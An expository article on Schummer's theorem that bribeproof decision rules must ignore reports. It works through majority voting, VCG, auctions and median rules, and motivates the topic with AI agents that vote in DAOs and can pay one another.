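# Bribeproof decision rules for AI agents that can pay each other

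## What is a bribe in a shared decision?

A decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns reports from several participants into one outcome for all of them. Elections, auctions and a show of hands in a committee are all decision rules. A rule is bribeproof if no participant can gain by misreporting its own preferences, and no participant can pay another to misreport so that both gain. The term comes from the economist James Schummer's *Manipulation through Bribes* (2000), which also proves that when agents can pay in money and their possible preferences are varied enough, only rules that ignore every report are bribeproof.

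In this literature, an agent is anyone or anything with preferences over the outcome. For most of the theory's history, agents were people and firms, but they now also include software. The clearest cases are in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with blockchain tokens on how to spend a common treasury or change a piece of financial software. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, built an AI voter and compared its choices with the recorded results of 3,383 past proposals from eight large DAOs. In the UOMI Network, an example from *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026), agents cast real votes for tokenholders, following rules fixed in advance. In a proposed design called *QOC DAO* (2025), AI agents score each proposal against weighted criteria, and the organisation accepts the combined score as its final decision, with no human review.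 *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a whole economy in which AI agents draft, debate and vote on policies. A draft technical standard for group decisions among AI agents, ERC-8436, entered the Ethereum blockchain's standards repository in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026).

Outside blockchains, developers may also ask several language models to vote on which candidate answer to use. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) lists this use among the reasons to study how models vote.

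AI agents also have ways to pay. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) counts four emerging standards that let them pay for goods and services. The most widely used, x402, makes a payment part of an ordinary web request. Most of the volume on x402 does not come from AI agents, so agents pay this way less than they could. Still, an agent that can pay for data can probably pay for a vote.

### Types, reports and two kinds of payment

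Each agent has a type, which is its true preferences over the possible outcomes. The rule uses only the types that agents report, and a report may be false. From the reports, the rule determines the outcome and, in some designs, official payments, such as a tax on one agent or compensation to another. A side payment is money that passes between agents outside the rule, and a bribe is a side payment made in exchange for a false report.

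Schummer assumes that preferences are quasi-linear, which means that an agent's payoff is the value it puts on the outcome plus the amount of money it holds. An extra unit of money is then worth the same to an agent whichever outcome is chosen and however rich the agent is. The assumption is doubtful for people facing large sums, but it simplifies the accounting because a side payment of 0.3 lowers the payer's payoff by 0.3 and raises the receiver's by the same amount.

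Suppose three AI agents must choose between options A and B by majority vote. Only the difference in value between the two options matters, so we can set the value of B to zero for everyone. Agent 1 values A at −0.1, agent 2 at 0.8 and agent 3 at −0.9. Agents 1 and 3 prefer B, so B wins two votes to one.

Now agent 2 offers agent 1 a side payment of 0.3 to vote for A.

| Agent | Value of A (B = 0) | Payoff with honest votes (B wins) | Side payment | Payoff after the bribe (A wins) |
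|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Total | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

Both parties to the deal gain, as they would have with any payment between 0.1 and 0.8. Agent 3 loses 0.9, and the three together end up 0.2 worse off than under honest voting. Agent 1 is a good target because it is pivotal (its vote changes the outcome, given the other votes) and barely cares which option wins. Agent 3 is also pivotal, but agent 2 would have to pay it more than 0.9 for its vote, and A is worth only 0.8 to agent 2.

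A bribe can also increase total value. If agent 3 had valued A at −0.3, the same deal would have raised the total from 0 to 0.4, because the bribe would have made up for majority voting's failure to count how strongly each agent feels. Bribeproofness rules out both kinds of deal, since it concerns only whether a rule's outcome follows from honest reports, not whether that outcome is good.

Agent 3 might outbid agent 2 and pay agent 1 to vote honestly, since it has 0.9 at stake and agent 2 has 0.8. But agent 3 would then be paying for a vote that agent 1 would otherwise have given for nothing, and it cannot respond at all if it never hears of agent 2's offer.

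### Schummer's condition

Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof, meaning that no agent can gain by misreporting its type, whatever the others report. An agent that votes against its preferred option can only help the other option win. Agent 1 in the example therefore has no reason to lie unless another agent pays it to.

To state the condition in symbols, let θ be the list of all the agents' true types, and let θ′ be the same list with agent i's entry, and no other, replaced by a false one. Write uᵢ(θ) for agent i's payoff when the agents report θ: the value it truly puts on the resulting outcome, plus any official payment. Write uᵢ(θ′) for its payoff, still by its true preferences, when it sends the false report. A rule is bribeproof if, for every θ, every pair of agents i and j and every false report by i, there is no payment b for which both of these hold:

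uᵢ(θ′) + b > uᵢ(θ)

uⱼ(θ′) − b > uⱼ(θ)

Here j is the briber and i the bribed agent. The first line means that i prefers lying and taking the money to telling the truth. The second means that j prefers paying for the lie to having i tell the truth without payment. Only i lies. If i and j are the same agent and b is zero, both lines mean that the agent gains by lying on its own, so a bribeproof rule must also be strategy-proof. Schummer defends this choice by arguing that it would be odd to forbid bribes while letting an agent profit from a lie that nobody paid for.

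A suitable b exists exactly when the two agents' payoffs add up to more after the lie than before it, since they can then divide the surplus so that both gain. Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer (2018) write the condition this way in *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains*. Comparing the two sums is usually the quickest way to check a rule. In the voting example, the sum for agents 1 and 2 rises from 0 to 0.7, so we know a bribe exists without having to guess its size.

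The condition is a worst-case test, so a rule fails if a profitable deal exists for even one combination of types. The definition assumes that the two agents can find the deal and will both keep to it.

### Charging agents for the loss they cause

A designer might hope to remove the temptation to bribe by using a less crude rule than majority voting. The best-known candidate is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Agents report how much they value each outcome, and the rule selects the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each pivotal agent then pays for the loss it causes the others, which is the highest total value they could have had without it minus the total value they get with it.

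Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives a short proof that reporting truthfully is each agent's best policy under this rule. After the payment, an agent's payoff equals its own value for the outcome, plus the values the others reported for that outcome, minus an amount that its own report cannot affect. The agent therefore wants the outcome with the highest sum of its own true value and the others' reported values. The rule selects that outcome when the agent reports truthfully.

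With the three agents from before, the reports sum to −0.1 + 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.2, so B wins. Without agent 3, the other two reports would sum to 0.7 and A would win. Agent 3 is therefore pivotal and owes 0.7, which is less than the 0.9 it would lose under A. The other two agents are not pivotal and owe nothing.

Agent 3 can do better by paying 0.1 to agent 1 to report −0.9 instead of −0.1. B still wins, but the reports of agents 1 and 2 now sum to −0.1, so B would have won without agent 3, and agent 3 owes nothing. Agent 1 is 0.1 better off. Agent 3 has spent 0.1 to avoid a charge of 0.7, and whoever collects the official payments receives 0.7 less.

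That deal leaves the outcome the same and only costs the collector money, but bribes under VCG can also change the outcome. Suppose agent 2 pays agent 1 a bribe of 0.3 to report +1. The reports now sum to 0.9 and A wins. The other two reports sum to −0.1, so agent 1 is pivotal and owes a charge of 0.1. It loses 0.1 from the outcome and 0.1 from the charge but gains 0.3 from the bribe, for a payoff of 0.1. Agent 2 owes no charge, since A would have won without its report, and it keeps 0.5 after paying the bribe. So the same bribe that overturned the majority vote also overturns the VCG outcome, and agent 3 again loses out.

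The problem extends beyond these numbers and this formula for the charges. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, studied yes-or-no decisions on a public project and considered every rule that selects the outcome with the highest total value and makes honesty each agent's best policy. They showed that, for any coalition size from two agents to all but one, no such rule withstands coalitions of that size whose members coordinate their reports and pool their payoffs.

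The simplest example is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This is VCG for a single item, since the winner pays for depriving the runner-up of the item. A bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays, so it does best to bid what the item is worth to it. Mihalák and colleagues give an example of two bidders who value the item at 10 and 9. If both bid honestly, the first wins at a price of 9 and gains 1. If the first instead pays the second to bid 1, the price drops to 1, so the two bidders have a gain of 9 to share and the seller receives 8 less.

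### Why pairs, and why only one liar?

An older and more familiar safeguard is coalitional strategy-proofness, also called group strategy-proofness. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010), in *Individual versus group strategy-proofness*, define a rule as group strategy-proof if no group of agents can manipulate the outcome to its benefit by declaring false preferences. The group may be any size and every member may lie, but the definition leaves out side payments.

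Schummer thought coalitional strategy-proofness was too strong in one respect and too weak in another. It requires a rule to withstand even very large coalitions, whose members would all have to know each other's preferences and coordinate their reports, and in many settings only a few unreasonable rules satisfy it. But it doesn't account for payments, and two agents who can coordinate a lie can presumably also arrange a payment. He therefore allowed payments but considered only the smallest possible conspiracy, in which one agent pays another to lie.

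Schummer's condition is weaker than protection against every coalition that can share money, and even than protection against every pair. Green and Laffont give an example with three agents who value a project at −3, +1 and +1. If all three report honestly, the project is rejected. If the two supporters both report +3, the project goes ahead and neither owes anything under VCG, so each gains 1 without any side payment. But if only one of them lies, the liar owes 2, which equals the pair's total gain from the project and leaves nothing to fund a bribe. Schummer's condition therefore does not count the pair's joint lie as a violation. Mihalák and colleagues use the name strong bribeproofness for the stricter condition that also rules out such joint lies.

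Auctions have the same gap. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a sale of two radio licences in which one bidder will pay 2 billion dollars for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while two others value one licence each at 0.5 billion. The small bidders should lose, but if each bids 2 billion, both win and pay nothing. This works only if both overbid. If just one does, both still win, but the overbidder pays 1.5 billion for a licence it values at 0.5 billion. The other small bidder gains only 0.5 billion, which can't cover the overbidder's 1 billion loss.

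A rule is coalitionally strategy-proof if no group can make all its members better off by lying together, without side payments. In general, this condition neither implies bribeproofness nor follows from it. Majority voting between two options is coalitionally strategy-proof, because everyone who would gain from a switch to A already votes for A, but a bribe of 0.3 is enough to manipulate it. Schummer gives a rule that is bribeproof but not coalitionally strategy-proof. Two agents have two possible types each, and for one combination of types, both get a payoff of 0 if they report honestly. If both lie, each gets 1. If only one lies, one agent gets 2 and the other gets −10, so no side payment can leave both better off.

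Schummer deliberately chose the weak version. His theorem is about the restrictions bribeproofness places on a rule, and a weak condition makes it harder to attribute the result to an overly demanding definition. A designer who wants protection against every group that can share money must still satisfy this condition.

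## Why does a bribeproof rule have to ignore what agents report?

Schummer proves the result in four theorems, all by varying agent i's report while holding the other reports fixed and tracking the payoff of agent j, the possible briber. If the rule is bribeproof, j's payoff cannot jump as i's report varies, and on most connected domains it cannot change at all. If we also assume, roughly, that any agent might like any outcome a bit more than it does, the rule must give the same result whatever anyone reports.

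### A jump in payoff can fund a bribe

In the three-agent voting example, suppose A is still worth 0.8 to agent 2 and −0.9 to agent 3, but agent 1's value for A varies. Agent 1 has the deciding vote under majority voting, so B wins when agent 1's value for A is just below zero and A wins when it is just above. Agent 2's payoff jumps from 0 to 0.8 at zero, where agent 1 is nearly indifferent between A and B. If agent 1 values A at −0.01, it loses only 0.01 by voting for A, and agent 2 can offer it anything up to 0.8 to do so.

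If agent 1's value is positive, agent 3 is the likely briber and would pay up to 0.9 to stop agent 1 from voting for A. Honest voting is therefore safe from bribes only if agent 1's value is at most −0.8 or at least 0.9.

The general argument starts from the fact that, under a bribeproof rule, agent i's honest report maximises both uᵢ and the sum uᵢ + uⱼ. Now suppose t and t′ are two possible types of agent i whose values for any outcome differ by at most ε. The next step is to work out how much type t can lose by reporting t′.

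- Type t′ likes the result of reporting t′ at least as much as the result of reporting t, because the rule is strategy-proof.
- Type t values each of these two results within ε of the value that t′ puts on it.
- So type t can prefer its own honest result by at most 2ε, and that is the most the lie can cost.

If the lie raised j's payoff by more than 2ε, j could cover the cost and both would gain. Bribeproofness rules this out, and the same argument works with t and t′ exchanged. Writing uⱼ(t) for j's payoff when i reports t, we get

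|uⱼ(t′) − uⱼ(t)| ≤ 2ε.

As the two types get closer, ε shrinks to zero and so does the difference in j's payoff. j's payoff is therefore a continuous function of i's report, which is Schummer's first theorem. If a rule has a jump in it, a bribe can work even when most of the money is lost in transfer, because i loses almost nothing by lying near the jump.

The theorem needs the set of outcomes to be closed and bounded. Otherwise, two types with nearly the same label can have very different values for some remote outcome, and ε need not shrink. Schummer gives an example with outcomes from zero to infinity in which a bribeproof rule has a jump. An agent who lied to exploit the jump would lose at least 1.5, while the other agent would gain only 0.5.

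### Why an official payment does not repair majority voting

The designer cannot cancel the jump with an official payment based on agent 2's report. Charging agent 2 exactly 0.8 whenever A wins would leave it with 0 from either option, and so with no reason to bribe anyone. But the figure 0.8 comes only from agent 2's own report. If the charge follows that report, agent 2 will report 0.01, get A just as before and pay 0.01.

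To keep agent 2 honest, the rule can base agent 2's charge for a given outcome on the other agents' reports, but not on agent 2's own report. A charge of 0.5 cancels the jump in agent 2's payoff only if agent 2 values A at exactly 0.5. If it values A at 0.8, it still gains 0.3 when A wins, so it can offer agent 1 up to 0.3.

This argument depends on majority voting, under which the outcome switches when agent 1's value crosses zero, however much agent 2 cares. The VCG mechanism removes the jump by moving the switching point. With agents 2 and 3 as before, A wins under VCG once agent 1's value exceeds 0.1, because the three values then sum to more than zero. The rule calculates agent 2's charge from the other two reports alone. At the switching point this charge is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so agent 2 gains nothing from the switch. But agent 2's charge falls as agent 1's reported value rises further.

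| Agent 1's reported value for A | Agent 2's payoff, majority vote | Agent 2's payoff, VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose agent 1's true value is 0.3. Under VCG it is pivotal and owes 0.1. It would still owe 0.1 if it reported 0.4, because its charge depends only on the other agents' reports, but the lie would save 0.1 for agent 2. If agent 2 pays agent 1 any amount below 0.1 to lie, both are better off. So VCG isn't bribeproof, even though it passes the continuity test.

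### With finitely many outcomes, the payoff cannot move

Schummer's second theorem is that, when the set of outcomes is finite and the domain is connected, a bribeproof rule must make each agent's payoff independent of what the others report. The theorem depends on lies like the one in the VCG example, which don't change the liar's own payoff.

When the other agents' reports are fixed, each report by agent i leads to an outcome and an official payment to i. The list of these pairs is i's menu. Two reports that lead to the same outcome must give i the same payment, because otherwise i would always send the one that pays more. With finitely many outcomes, the menu is therefore finite. Strategy-proofness means that the rule always gives i its favourite item on the menu.

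Let t be agent i's true type. Because the menu is finite, there is a smallest gap between how much type t values its favourite items (there may be ties) and how much it values any other item. A type t′ close enough to t will not rank any of those other items first. So when i reports t′, the rule still gives it one of t's favourites, and a small enough lie leaves i no worse off.

If a lie that cost agent i nothing raised agent j's payoff by any amount, j would pay i to tell it. Under a bribeproof rule, then, j's payoff when i reports its true type t is at least as high as at every report close to t. This holds for every t, so every possible type of agent i is a local maximum of j's payoff.

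A continuous function on a connected domain can have a local maximum at every point only if it is constant. Consider a path of possible types from t to any other type, and suppose j's payoff rises above its starting level somewhere along it. Arbitrarily close to the last point before the first such rise are types with a higher payoff, so that point is not a local maximum. The payoff can't end up lower either, because it would then rise along the same path in reverse.

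Continuity matters here because a step function can also have a local maximum at every point. Agent 2's payoff under majority voting stays at 0, then jumps to 0.8 and stays there, so with a suitable way of breaking ties every point is a local maximum. Majority voting fails to be bribeproof only because of this jump, while under VCG the payoff has no jump and the rule fails because the payoff slopes.

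If a domain has several separate connected pieces, the argument applies within each piece but not between them, which makes some of the exceptions to the theorem possible.

### With infinitely many outcomes, small lies are still cheap

Many decisions have a continuous range of outcomes, such as the size of a shared budget. The previous proof fails for these decisions because an infinite menu may contain items that are only slightly worse than the favourite, and an agent may lose something by telling even a tiny lie. The result still holds because this loss is usually tiny compared with what the other agent gains from the lie.

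Suppose three agents choose a budget between 0 and 1. An agent whose ideal budget is t values budget y at −(y − t)². The agents' ideals are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the rule selects the median report, with no official payments. Honest reports give a budget of 0.5, which is the middle agent's ideal. The agent with an ideal of 0.8 would like the middle agent to report a higher number.

| Middle agent reports | Cost to the middle agent | Gain to the agent with ideal 0.8 |
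|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.51 | 0.0001 | 0.0059 |

When the lie shrinks to a tenth of its size, the middle agent's loss falls to a hundredth, but the other agent's gain falls only to about an eighth. The loss is second-order in the size of the lie, and the gain is first-order. This is because the middle agent's utility levels off smoothly at its own ideal, so a small shift in the outcome loses it almost nothing, while the other agent's utility is still rising in the direction of the shift. However small the lie, the other agent gains enough to pay the middle agent for its loss and still be better off.

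Schummer's third theorem generalises this to what he calls smoothly connected domains. A domain is smoothly connected if any type can change into any other along a path of possible types on which

- the value of each outcome changes differentiably, that is, with a definite rate of change at every point and no kinks, and
- a single number K limits that rate for all outcomes and all points on the path.

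The smoothness condition concerns how the value of a fixed outcome changes with the type. In the budget example, the value of y changes at the rate 2(y − t) as the ideal t moves. This rate is never more than 2 in size, so the domain qualifies. If the value were −|y − t|, it would have a kink where t passes y. Moving the budget by 0.01 would lower the middle agent's value by the full 0.01 and raise the other agent's by at most that much, which is how the median rule can escape the theorem.

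The definition and the central lemma come from Holmström's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979). Holmström wanted to know when Groves schemes, the family of payment rules that includes VCG, are the only ones that make honesty each agent's best policy while selecting the outcome with the highest total value. Schummer saw that the same lemma is enough to answer the question about bribes.

Let x run from 0 to 1 along the path from one type of agent i to another, and let g(x) be agent j's payoff when i reports x. Reporting honestly maximises i's own payoff, and under a bribeproof rule it also maximises i's payoff plus g. The proof that g is constant has three parts.

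First, g changes by at most 2Kd between two types a distance d apart on the path. Their values for any outcome differ by at most Kd, so the 2ε argument applies with ε = Kd.

Second, the slope of g is zero at almost every point where it exists. An agent whose true type is near x may lose by reporting x instead. This loss is never negative, and it is zero if the true type is x. For almost every x, the loss as a function of the true type also has a definite slope at x, which must be zero because otherwise the loss would be negative on one side. So when the true type is a small distance d from x, the loss is much smaller than d. If g had a nonzero slope s at x, an agent on the side where g is lower could report x and raise j's payoff by roughly |s|·d. For small enough d, this gain exceeds the loss, so j could profitably bribe the agent to report x.

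Third, a function with a speed limit and zero slope almost everywhere is constant. The speed limit is needed because some continuous functions without one increase even though their slope is zero at almost every point.

Holmström shows that every convex domain is smoothly connected, at least for the efficient rules he studies. A domain is convex if every weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible. The set of all continuous valuations is convex, and so is the set of all concave ones, in which each further unit of a good is worth no more than the last. Without smooth connectedness, a payment scheme outside the Groves family can work. Holmström constructs a two-agent example of this, in which one agent's value for each decision lacks a rate of change at a single point.

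### Every agent gets its favourite result

When no agent's payoff depends on what the others report, the rule is in a strange position. Schummer calls it all-dictatorial: every agent gets its best payoff among all the results that the rule can ever produce. Write vᵢ(y; θᵢ) for the value that agent i of type θᵢ puts on outcome y, and y(θ) and mᵢ(θ) for the outcome and i's official payment when the agents report θ. The condition is that for every agent i and any two lists of types θ and θ′,

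vᵢ(y(θ); θᵢ) + mᵢ(θ) ≥ vᵢ(y(θ′); θᵢ) + mᵢ(θ′).

To derive it, suppose the agents' true types are θ, but agent i prefers the result the rule gives for θ′. The other agents switch their reports, one at a time, from their entries in θ to their entries in θ′, while i keeps reporting its true type. None of these switches affects i's payoff. If i then reports its own entry in θ′, it gets the result it preferred. It would gain by lying, so the rule would not be strategy-proof.

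Conversely, if everyone already has the best result the rule can produce, no lie can raise anyone's payoff, so lying creates no surplus to pay for a bribe. This holds for groups of any size, even if all their members lie and pool their money. So on these domains, any rule that satisfies Schummer's weak condition also resists every larger conspiracy.

An all-dictatorial rule can still respond to reports. In Schummer's example, two agents are in neighbouring offices, each with an air conditioner. An agent's type is the value it gets from having its own unit on. Agent 2's unit is quiet, but agent 1's is noisy and lowers agent 2's payoff by exactly 1 whenever it runs, whatever agent 2's type. The rule lets agent 2 decide whether to run its own unit, and lets agent 1 run the noisy one if it pays agent 2 an official compensation of 1.

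All four combinations of on and off can occur, so the rule is far from constant. Yet neither agent can affect the other's payoff, so neither has a reason to bribe the other. Agent 1 doesn't notice the quiet unit, and the compensation leaves agent 2 exactly as well off with the noise as without it.

The rule works because the designer already knows what the noise costs agent 2. Suppose instead that the cost could be anything between 0.5 and 1.5, and only agent 2 knows it. If the true cost is 1.5, the fixed compensation of 1 leaves agent 2 short by 0.5. If agent 1 values its air conditioner at 1.2, it gains only 0.2 by running it and paying the compensation. Agent 2 can therefore pay agent 1, say, 0.3 to report a low value and leave the unit off. Compensating agent 2 for the cost it reports would give it a reason to exaggerate, for the same reason that the charge of 0.8 failed in the vote.

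Purchasing can have the same structure as the two offices. Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, studies a buyer who wants units of one good from several suppliers with private costs. Each supplier cares only about its own quantity and payment. Bribeproofness then means that each supplier faces a price schedule that the others' reports cannot change, and picks the quantity that suits it best. The reports determine how much the buyer gets, but no supplier's report affects another supplier's payoff.

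### Conflict leaves only the constant rule

In a vote on a shared outcome, agents do care about the same thing and may want opposite results. Schummer's fourth theorem expresses this as a condition on the domain. A domain is monotonically closed if, for every possible type of an agent and every outcome y, there is another possible type with which the agent would value y more relative to every other outcome. The three-agent vote meets this condition if agents may value option A at any number, positive or negative. The two-office example doesn't, because agent 1 can never prefer "both units on" to "only mine on".

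If the domain is connected and monotonically closed, and either the set of outcomes is finite or the domain is smoothly connected, then every bribeproof rule is constant. The proof is short given the all-dictatorial condition.

1. Suppose the rule can produce two different results. They must differ in the outcome and not merely in the official payments. If the outcome were the same, some agent would receive more money in one result than in the other, and whenever it got the smaller payment it would not be getting its favourite result.
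2. Call the two outcomes y and y′. The rule produces y for some list of types, and for those types y, with its official payments, is a favourite of every agent. Pick one agent, i, and replace its type by one that likes y even more relative to everything else. For this new type the result with y is the only favourite.
3. Do the same for a different agent, j, and the outcome y′. There is a possible type of j whose only favourite is the result with y′.
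4. Now let i and j have these two types at the same time. The rule must give i its favourite, so it must choose y. It must also give j its favourite, so it must choose y′. It can't do both.

In the vote, this means one agent strongly prefers A and another strongly prefers B. A rule that could choose either option would have to satisfy both agents at once, which is impossible. The only way to never give any agent a worse result than the rule could have given it is to always choose the same option.

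If values for A range from −1 to 1 inclusive, the domain is not monotonically closed, because an agent at 1 cannot value A more highly. A bribeproof rule then doesn't have to be constant. For example, a rule can choose A and charge every agent 1 if they all report exactly 1, and otherwise choose B without charges. The theorem doesn't exclude this rule, but the rule helps no agent, since every agent still gets a payoff of zero in every case.

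### What the proof does not assume

Schummer's theorems don't assume budget balance, so that requirement can't explain the result. Budget balance means that official payments add up to zero, so the rule needs no outside money and leaves no surplus. Economists often require it, and it is known to cause problems for VCG. In Schummer's theorems, the designer may subsidise the agents without limit, or tax them and discard the proceeds, using any formula.

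The theorems also don't require efficiency, meaning that the outcome has the highest total value, or any kind of fairness, so giving up both doesn't help. Suppose the designer makes agent 1 a dictator, so that its report alone settles the vote. This rule is strategy-proof but neither fair nor efficient, and agents 2 and 3 can still bribe agent 1 whenever it cares less about the outcome than they do. The opportunity for bribery comes from letting one agent's report affect another agent's payoff, and nearly every reason for holding a vote involves doing that.

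The theorem assumes that the two agents can find the deal and will keep to it. Schummer points to a result by Jacques Crémer in which some VCG-type rules resist manipulation by pairs of agents that don't know each other's types. The proof also needs quasi-linear preferences, because it repeatedly adds the briber's payoff to the liar's.

### Earlier and later proofs

Economists knew by the 1970s that efficient rules were open to this kind of collusion. Green and Laffont proved that no efficient, strategy-proof rule can withstand all coalitions, and they credit Elaine Bennett and David Conn with an independent proof. Green and Laffont start from the fact that such a rule must be a Groves scheme. They then treat a coalition as one large agent, whose members will jointly report honestly only if the coalition also faces a Groves scheme.

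For a pair, the contradiction takes only a little arithmetic. Let agents 1 and 2 report values w₁ and w₂ for the project, and let everyone else report zero. The project goes ahead if w₁ + w₂ is at least zero. In a Groves scheme, each agent receives the other agents' total reported value if the project goes ahead, plus an amount that its own report can't affect. Call these amounts h₁(w₂) and h₂(w₁). If the pair counts as one agent, its combined payment may not depend on its own reports at all when the outsiders report zero, except through the decision. Working this out gives

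h₁(w₂) + h₂(w₁) = k − max(0, w₁ + w₂),

where k is a constant. Now try four pairs of reports. For (1, 1) and (−1, −1) the right-hand sides add up to 2k − 2. For (1, −1) and (−1, 1) they add up to 2k. But the left-hand sides add up to the same thing in both cases, namely h₁(1) + h₁(−1) + h₂(1) + h₂(−1). No choice of h₁ and h₂ can satisfy the equation.

This proof needs efficiency from the start, because efficiency makes the rule a Groves scheme. It also covers only two outcomes and lets both members of the pair lie. Schummer drops the efficiency requirement, allows many outcomes and lets only one agent lie. He calls his theorem a substantial strengthening of the earlier one for coalitions of two. Green and Laffont's result still matters for larger groups, because it shows that an efficient rule can't resist groups of, say, five even if it tolerates deals between pairs.

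Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, extended the impossibility to a public good that can come in any amount. They assume everything varies smoothly, so the incentive conditions become equations about rates of change. If j gains nothing by lying on its own, and i and j together gain nothing when j lies, then subtracting one condition from the other shows that i's payoff cannot change with j's report, which is the core of Schummer's later theorem.

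Their next step is the continuous version of the failed charge of 0.8. Whenever j's report changes the amount of the good, i's official payment must exactly offset the change in i's benefit. But how much i benefits from a bit more of the good depends on i's type, and the need to keep i honest already restricts how i's payment can vary with its own report. Both requirements can hold only if i's type doesn't affect that benefit or j's report doesn't affect the amount. Laffont and Maskin's assumptions about the variety of preferences exclude both possibilities, so allowing even one pair to share money rules out every efficient and strategy-proof rule of this smooth kind.

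An impossibility theorem like this shows only that some profitable deal exists, and the deal may be small or rare. Most of Green and Laffont's paper is a partial defence of VCG. They consider coalitions whose members don't know what outsiders will report, in a population whose values follow a normal distribution. In a large population, the best plan is for each member to report roughly the coalition's total value as its own. The lie helps only if it changes the decision or the charges, which becomes less likely as the number of outsiders grows. For coalitions smaller than about the square root of the population, the chance that any of them can expect to gain more than a given amount per member goes to zero as the population grows, which is some reassurance for a referendum but very little for a committee of five.

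Later work has made the impossibility harder to avoid. *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions* (Mizukami, 2003) proves that a bribeproof rule must be constant without Schummer's requirement that the set of outcomes be finite or the domain smoothly connected. It also replaces monotonical closedness with a weaker condition. A designer therefore can't count on kinks in the agents' preferences to make a useful rule possible. Any such proof still needs some restriction on preferences, however, because the median rule is bribeproof when every agent's value falls at the same steady rate on both sides of its ideal.

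## Which rules still respond to reports and resist bribes?

The median rule is Schummer's first example of a bribeproof rule that isn't constant. It resists bribes provided every agent loses exactly one unit of payoff per unit of distance between the outcome and the agent's ideal. The other known non-constant bribeproof rules for agents that pay in money need equally special preferences, and small changes to those preferences usually make the rules vulnerable to bribes.

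### Moving the median costs as much as it gains

Suppose three agents have ideal budgets of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and an agent with ideal t values budget y at −|y − t|. Honest reports give a budget of 0.5. If the middle agent reports 0.6 instead, the budget rises to 0.6 and the middle agent loses 0.1. The agent with an ideal of 0.8 gains 0.1, so compensating the middle agent would use up its whole gain. It could also bribe the agent with an ideal of 0.2 to report 0.7. The budget would then be 0.7, and the bribed agent would lose 0.2 while the briber gained 0.2, before any payment.

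At best, a pair breaks even on these deals. To push the median up, some agent whose ideal is at or below it must report a number above it. The outcome then moves directly away from that agent's ideal, so the agent loses one unit per unit of movement, and no other agent can gain more than that. The same is true for pushing the median down. Even if both members of a pair lie, at least one of them bears the full loss.

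Two agents who pool their money can profitably bribe the median agent. Suppose five agents have ideal budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Moving the budget from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves the middle agent 0.1 worse off, but the two agents above it gain 0.1 each. If each pays the middle agent 0.07, the middle agent ends up 0.04 ahead and each briber 0.03 ahead. This can't happen with three agents, because only one agent gains from any move away from the median.

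### Three ways to break the median rule

Suppose the outcome must be a whole number, such as one, two or three servers to rent, and the rule selects the whole number closest to the median report. The agents' ideals are 1, 2.4 and 3, so honest reports give two servers. The middle agent can change the outcome to three by reporting 2.6. It loses only 0.2 by doing so, because its ideal is 0.4 away from two and 0.6 away from three. The agent with an ideal of 3 gains 1, so it can easily pay the middle agent to lie.

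An agent acting alone still has no reason to lie. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020) shows that the median rule stays strategy-proof when its outcome is moved to the nearest feasible location and ties are broken in a fixed way. *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness* (Masso and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) describes a wider family of median rules that have jumps and are still strategy-proof when preferences are symmetric around the ideal. An agent whose ideal is at the midpoint of a jump is indifferent between the two sides, so any agent that prefers one side can buy its report.

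The step size limits how much a pair can gain from a bribe. If the rule could choose any multiple of 0.01, no pair could gain more than 0.01. The rule would be bribeproof again if the agents' ideals, like the outcomes, were always whole numbers, because moving the outcome from 2 to 3 would then leave an agent whose ideal is 2 a full unit worse off.

Unequal intensity does more harm. Suppose the middle agent, whose ideal is 0.5, still loses 1 per unit of distance, but the agent whose ideal is 0.8 loses 3. If the budget moves to 0.6, the middle agent loses 0.1 and the other gains 0.3. If it moves to 0.8, the middle agent loses 0.3 and the other gains 0.9, so the surplus grows with the size of the lie. A designer who knew which agent cared most could let that agent choose the budget alone, and no other single agent could afford to bribe it. But the designer would have to know this in advance,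 and everyone else's reports would have no effect.

The median rule also fails if preferences are smooth at the peak, as with the squared distances in the earlier budget example. The agents with ideals of 0.5 and 0.8 then do best together at 0.65, halfway between their ideals, where the middle agent loses 0.0225 and the other gains 0.0675. The size of the problem depends on the width of the flat part around the ideal. If an agent's value levels off only within 0.02 of its ideal, and otherwise falls one for one with distance, a pair can gain at most 0.02 by lying. They would be deterred if the deal cost more than that to arrange.

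### Separate decisions with a known side effect

Under the median rule, one agent's report changes another's payoff. Schummer's rule for the two offices with air conditioners avoids this because agent 1, when it runs its noisy unit, pays agent 2 exactly 1, the harm the noise does to agent 2. Agent 1 then runs the unit only when doing so is worth at least 1 to it, so the outcome is efficient as well as bribeproof.

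The decisions don't have to be fully separate, as long as the designer knows the side effect. Suppose agent 2's own air conditioner masks some of agent 1's noise, so that the noise does 0.4 of damage to agent 2 while its own unit is on and 1 while it is off. If agent 1 paid for the actual damage, it would save 0.6 whenever agent 2 turned its unit on, and it could bribe agent 2 to do so. The designer can prevent this by charging agent 1 a flat 1, compensating agent 2 for the actual damage and keeping the difference.

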